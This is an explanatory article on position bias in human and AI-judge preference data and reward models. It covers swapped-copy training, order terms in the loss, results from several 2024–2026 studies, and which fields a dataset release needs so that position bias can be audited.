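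Some position bias in models doesn't come from human raters. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained AI judges from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on 22,000 synthetic pairs, each with a good response and a deliberately worse one, and used no human preferences. In one test, swapping the responses changed the model's verdict on 44% of pairs before this training. Afterward, the judges that read both responses together still changed their verdicts on 29% to 37% of pairs. Position bias in a reward model is therefore weak evidence that the people who labeled its training data had a position bias too.

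Developers may accept this risk for greater accuracy. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3-Preference to train models that can read both responses and write an analysis before scoring them. The best of these scored 84.2% on the RM-Bench test, compared with 82.4% for the best model that read only one response. Each judgment took more than 100 times as much computing, and the gain may come from the written analysis rather than from reading the responses side by side.

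### When one model gets the better slot

Unbalanced order can mislead both kinds of reward model. Suppose models A and B write equally good responses, but A's response appears in the favored slot in 70% of comparisons. If raters choose that slot 53.3% of the time, A's win rate is:

0.7 × 0.533 + 0.3 × 0.467 = 0.513

If they choose it 86% of the time, as in Copilot Arena, A wins 64.4% of the time. The table also gives A's apparent lead in Elo points, a chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

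| A's share of the favored slot | A's win rate, 53.3% lean | Elo lead | A's win rate, 86% lean | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 50.7% | 5 | 57.2% | 50 |
| 70% | 51.3% | 9 | 64.4% | 103 |
| 90% | 52.6% | 18 | 78.8% | 228 |

A reward model is trained on the text of the responses, without the names A and B. Suppose A uses headings in 80% of its responses and B in 20%, and raters don't care about headings. When only one response in a pair has headings, it is A's about 94% of the time. With the 86% lean and A in the better slot 70% of the time, the response with headings therefore wins about 63% of these comparisons. The reward model will learn to score headings higher, and a chatbot trained to raise its score will add headings that raters never wanted. With the 53.3% lean, the response with headings wins only 51.2% of these comparisons, so the effect on the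 score is small.

The same thing can happen even when each model appears equally often in each slot. If a website put whichever response finished first at the top, short responses would appear there more often because they take less time to generate. Raters who favored the top slot would then teach the reward model to score short responses higher.

If uneven placement of models and annotator bias both contributed to the small leans in HelpSteer3-Preference, reward models trained on it could have learned some false credit of this kind. Randomizing the order of responses before collecting labels prevents this, but shuffling them in the file afterwards doesn't, because A's responses keep their extra wins.

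If the developer knows which response came first, an order term can help. Added to the usual penalty for a training pair, it gives:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + g·z)

r is the reward model's score, σ is the logistic curve, and z is 1 if the chosen response appeared first and −1 if it appeared second. The developer estimates g during training and drops it when using the scores. In the headings example, g would account for the advantage of the better slot, so headings would get no credit. This works only if the order varies and one value of g describes the bias well. If A's response had always appeared first, the developer couldn't separate the effect of the slot from the effect of A's style.

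### Training on swapped copies

A common way to stop a pair-reading model from favoring a side is to train it on each pair twice, swapping the responses and the label in the second copy. If X beat Y, one example has X first and "Response 1" as the answer, and the other has Y first and "Response 2" as the answer. A preference for Response 1 then lowers the penalty on one example but raises it on the other. In a Bradley-Terry model with an order term g, the total penalty for the two examples is lowest when g is zero.

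In 2024, Wang and colleagues used annotators' written justifications to train models that read two responses, wrote a comparison and named a winner. The model trained with additional copies of the comparisons, in which the two responses were swapped, scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 86.8 for the model trained without them.

| RewardBench category | With swapped copies | Without |
|---|---|---|
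| Chat | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Chat-Hard | 82.2 | 76.1 |
| Safety | 90.9 | 89.5 |
| Reasoning | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| Overall | 88.1 | 86.8 |

All of the net gain came from Chat-Hard, where the model must choose between a good response and a great one. The average of the other three categories fell slightly, from 90.4 to 90.1. Position bias should reduce accuracy most in close comparisons, so the pattern fits the researchers' view that the copies "likely" helped by reducing that bias.

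However, the copies also doubled the number of training examples. In the same experiments, training on one justification per pair instead of up to three lowered the Chat-Hard score from 82.2 to 71.7, so the model benefited from extra examples of the same pairs even when their order didn't change. Counting how often each version changed its verdict after a swap would have given more direct evidence.

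Whitehouse and colleagues did that count in 2025. They compared judges trained on each pair in one random order, judges trained on both orders, judges rewarded only when they were right in both orders, and a judge trained to score one response at a time. The results below come from about 12,700 pairs with known correct answers. The last column averages accuracy over the two orders, counting a tie between scores as half right.

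| 8B judge | Right in both orders | Verdict flips or ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 58.0% |
| Pairs, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Pairs, reward for being right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| One response at a time | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |

Training on each pair in both orders left the flip rate unchanged on one test. On a second test, with only 350 pairs, the rate fell from 32.9% to 27.7%. The original data was already in random order, so the unchanged rate doesn't show that adding swapped copies is useless for a dataset with a lopsided order.

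Rewarding consistency cut flips by eight points without making the judge more accurate on average. The judge was more often right in both orders, but also more often wrong in both. The four judges have nearly equal average accuracy. The one-response judge looks much better in the second column mainly because a pair-reading judge gets no credit there for a flipped verdict.

A flip also doesn't show which position a model favors, and accuracy alone can hide a strong preference for one position. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a study of image judges, measures position bias as accuracy in the original order minus accuracy in reversed order. But if the better image comes first in half the pairs, a judge that always picks the first image is 50% accurate in both orders, so the difference is zero. Recording how often the judge picks the first image in each order would reveal the preference.

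### What newer pair-reading models do

Recent projects usually combine balanced training data with a second safeguard. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs of creative writing in both orders. It scored the first response higher about 60% of the time. They kept the 500 pairs it judged correctly in both orders and trained their own model on each pair in both orders.

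Next, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct verdicts. The model then chose the first response close to 50% of the time overall, but the share still varied between batches of training examples, so they gave less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position the model was choosing too often. If it chose the first response in 60 of 100 examples, a correct choice of the first response counted 0.8 times as much as usual and a correct choice of the second counted 1.2 times as much.

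In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomize the order of the responses while training a judge called Rubric-ARM. When they use it to train a chatbot, the judge compares each new response with a reference response in both orders. The new response earns 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both. A judge that always chose the first response would give every new response 0.5, so the chatbot would learn nothing from the scores but would not be misled by them.

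In Xu and colleagues' tests, an older judge, RRM-7B, was 30% accurate on one set of instruction-following tasks with the responses in one fixed order and 76% accurate with them in the other. Rubric-ARM's accuracy varied by less than two points on all six tests. Xu and colleagues credit the shuffling, but they compared different judges instead of training Rubric-ARM with and without shuffling. The accuracy of Rubric-ARM's predecessor, which they didn't train with reinforcement learning, already varied by no more than about four points.

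Some models that read both items in a pair remain sensitive to their order. *ConsistRM* (2026) found that plain fine-tuning improved results by just 1.4 points when only verdicts that were right in both orders counted. *AesRM* (2026), a study of video quality, found that an existing judge called UniRM changed its verdict on 30% of pairs in one test and 10% in another when the order was swapped.

### A swapped copy repeats a wrong label

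Suppose a rater prefers X but clicks Y because Y is on the left. Y is still labeled the winner in a copy with the positions swapped, so the model gets two examples that wrongly favor Y. For a reward model that scores each response separately, the copy is a duplicate, because the training formula uses the scores of the chosen and rejected responses regardless of their order.

Adding a copy of each comparison with the responses swapped also leaves ordinary mistakes in place. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% agreement on repeated comparisons. If every disagreement came from independent errors, with no changes of opinion or ties, that would mean about one choice in five was wrong. Adding swapped copies of 1,000 such choices gives a model 2,000 examples based on only 1,000 human judgments.

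Correcting these errors requires new judgments, either repeats of the same comparisons with the order swapped or votes from other raters who see the responses in different orders. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) found that one person's ratings were unreliable, while ratings averaged across about nine people approached or reached good reliability.

### Which datasets record the order?

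Baselight's copy of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's influential 2022 collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, has two columns, "chosen" and "rejected." Neither shows which response the rater saw first. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, expects the same two columns when it loads such data.

If a dataset doesn't record the position of each response, nobody can fit an order term or check whether one style of response usually had the better position. Keeping only the chosen and rejected responses can also remove ties, the strength of each preference, and any record of who made the choice, so a low-effort click looks the same as a careful decision.

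If a model reads both responses together and the developer always put the chosen one first, the model could get every training example right by answering "Response 1." Developers therefore have to shuffle the pairs or add copies with the order swapped. The new order is unrelated to the order raters saw, so the model can't learn the raters' position bias from it, but any labels raters chose because of position are still wrong.

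De Langis and colleagues drew their 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had three new raters judge each one. Their data can show position bias in the new raters' judgments, but not in those of the original raters.

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference keep more information, because the sign of each preference score shows whether annotators preferred the first or second response. Separating the effect of position from that of quality still requires knowing which model wrote each response.

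LMSYS (2023) released Chatbot Arena data covering 20 models. Each of the 33,000 entries includes two model names and both full conversations, according to the description of a copy called *chatbot_arena_conversations*. If the file lists Model A first, as the voting screen did, an analyst could estimate the left side's advantage while accounting for differences between models. Even if a third of the votes were ties, the dataset would be large enough to detect a D of about 2 points, assuming the votes are independent.

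Later processing can make it harder to audit votes for position bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* arranges 128,287 votes by pair of models and scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and either a loss or a "both bad" vote as 0. Someone using only these numbers can't remove the "both bad" votes before calculating a first-pick share.

The collection by Broukhim and colleagues is closer to what an audit needs. Their 94 participants rated up to 20 pairs each, reading or hearing one response after the other. The data include which response came first and when each pair appeared in the session. On a 100-point scale, people rated the second response about 2.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.7. Ratings didn't drift over the session, but the advantage of coming second could still have grown. With roughly 940 choices in each half of the session before removing ties, an analysis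 could detect a change in D of about 13 points or more.

Broukhim and colleagues also show why a dataset release should identify the responses as well as their positions. When they compared raters' answers as "A," "B" or "tie," with letters assigned by presentation order, agreement was close to zero. Two people who preferred the same response gave opposite letters if they had seen it in opposite positions.

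A release that allows a full audit would include these fields:

| Field | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|
| Both responses, with the name of the model that wrote each | Separate position from quality |
| Each response's slot on the rater's screen, and the layout | Calculate the first-pick share and D |
| How the software assigned the order | Check for links between slot and model, length or speed |
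| Each rater's choice before any majority vote, including strength, ties and "both bad" | Measure individual bias and count decided comparisons correctly |
| A scrambled rater ID | Find raters with opposite leans |
| Time and place in the session | Test whether the bias grows with fatigue |
| A link between each repeat and the original judgment | Calculate agreement in swapped and unswapped order |
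| Excluded judgments, with the reason | Check whether low-effort choices favored one side |
| A mark on shuffled pairs and swapped copies | Keep the new order separate from what people saw |

Developers who want to keep the simple format could add one column recording whether the chosen response appeared first. That would be enough to calculate how often raters chose the first response and to add an order term when training a reward model.
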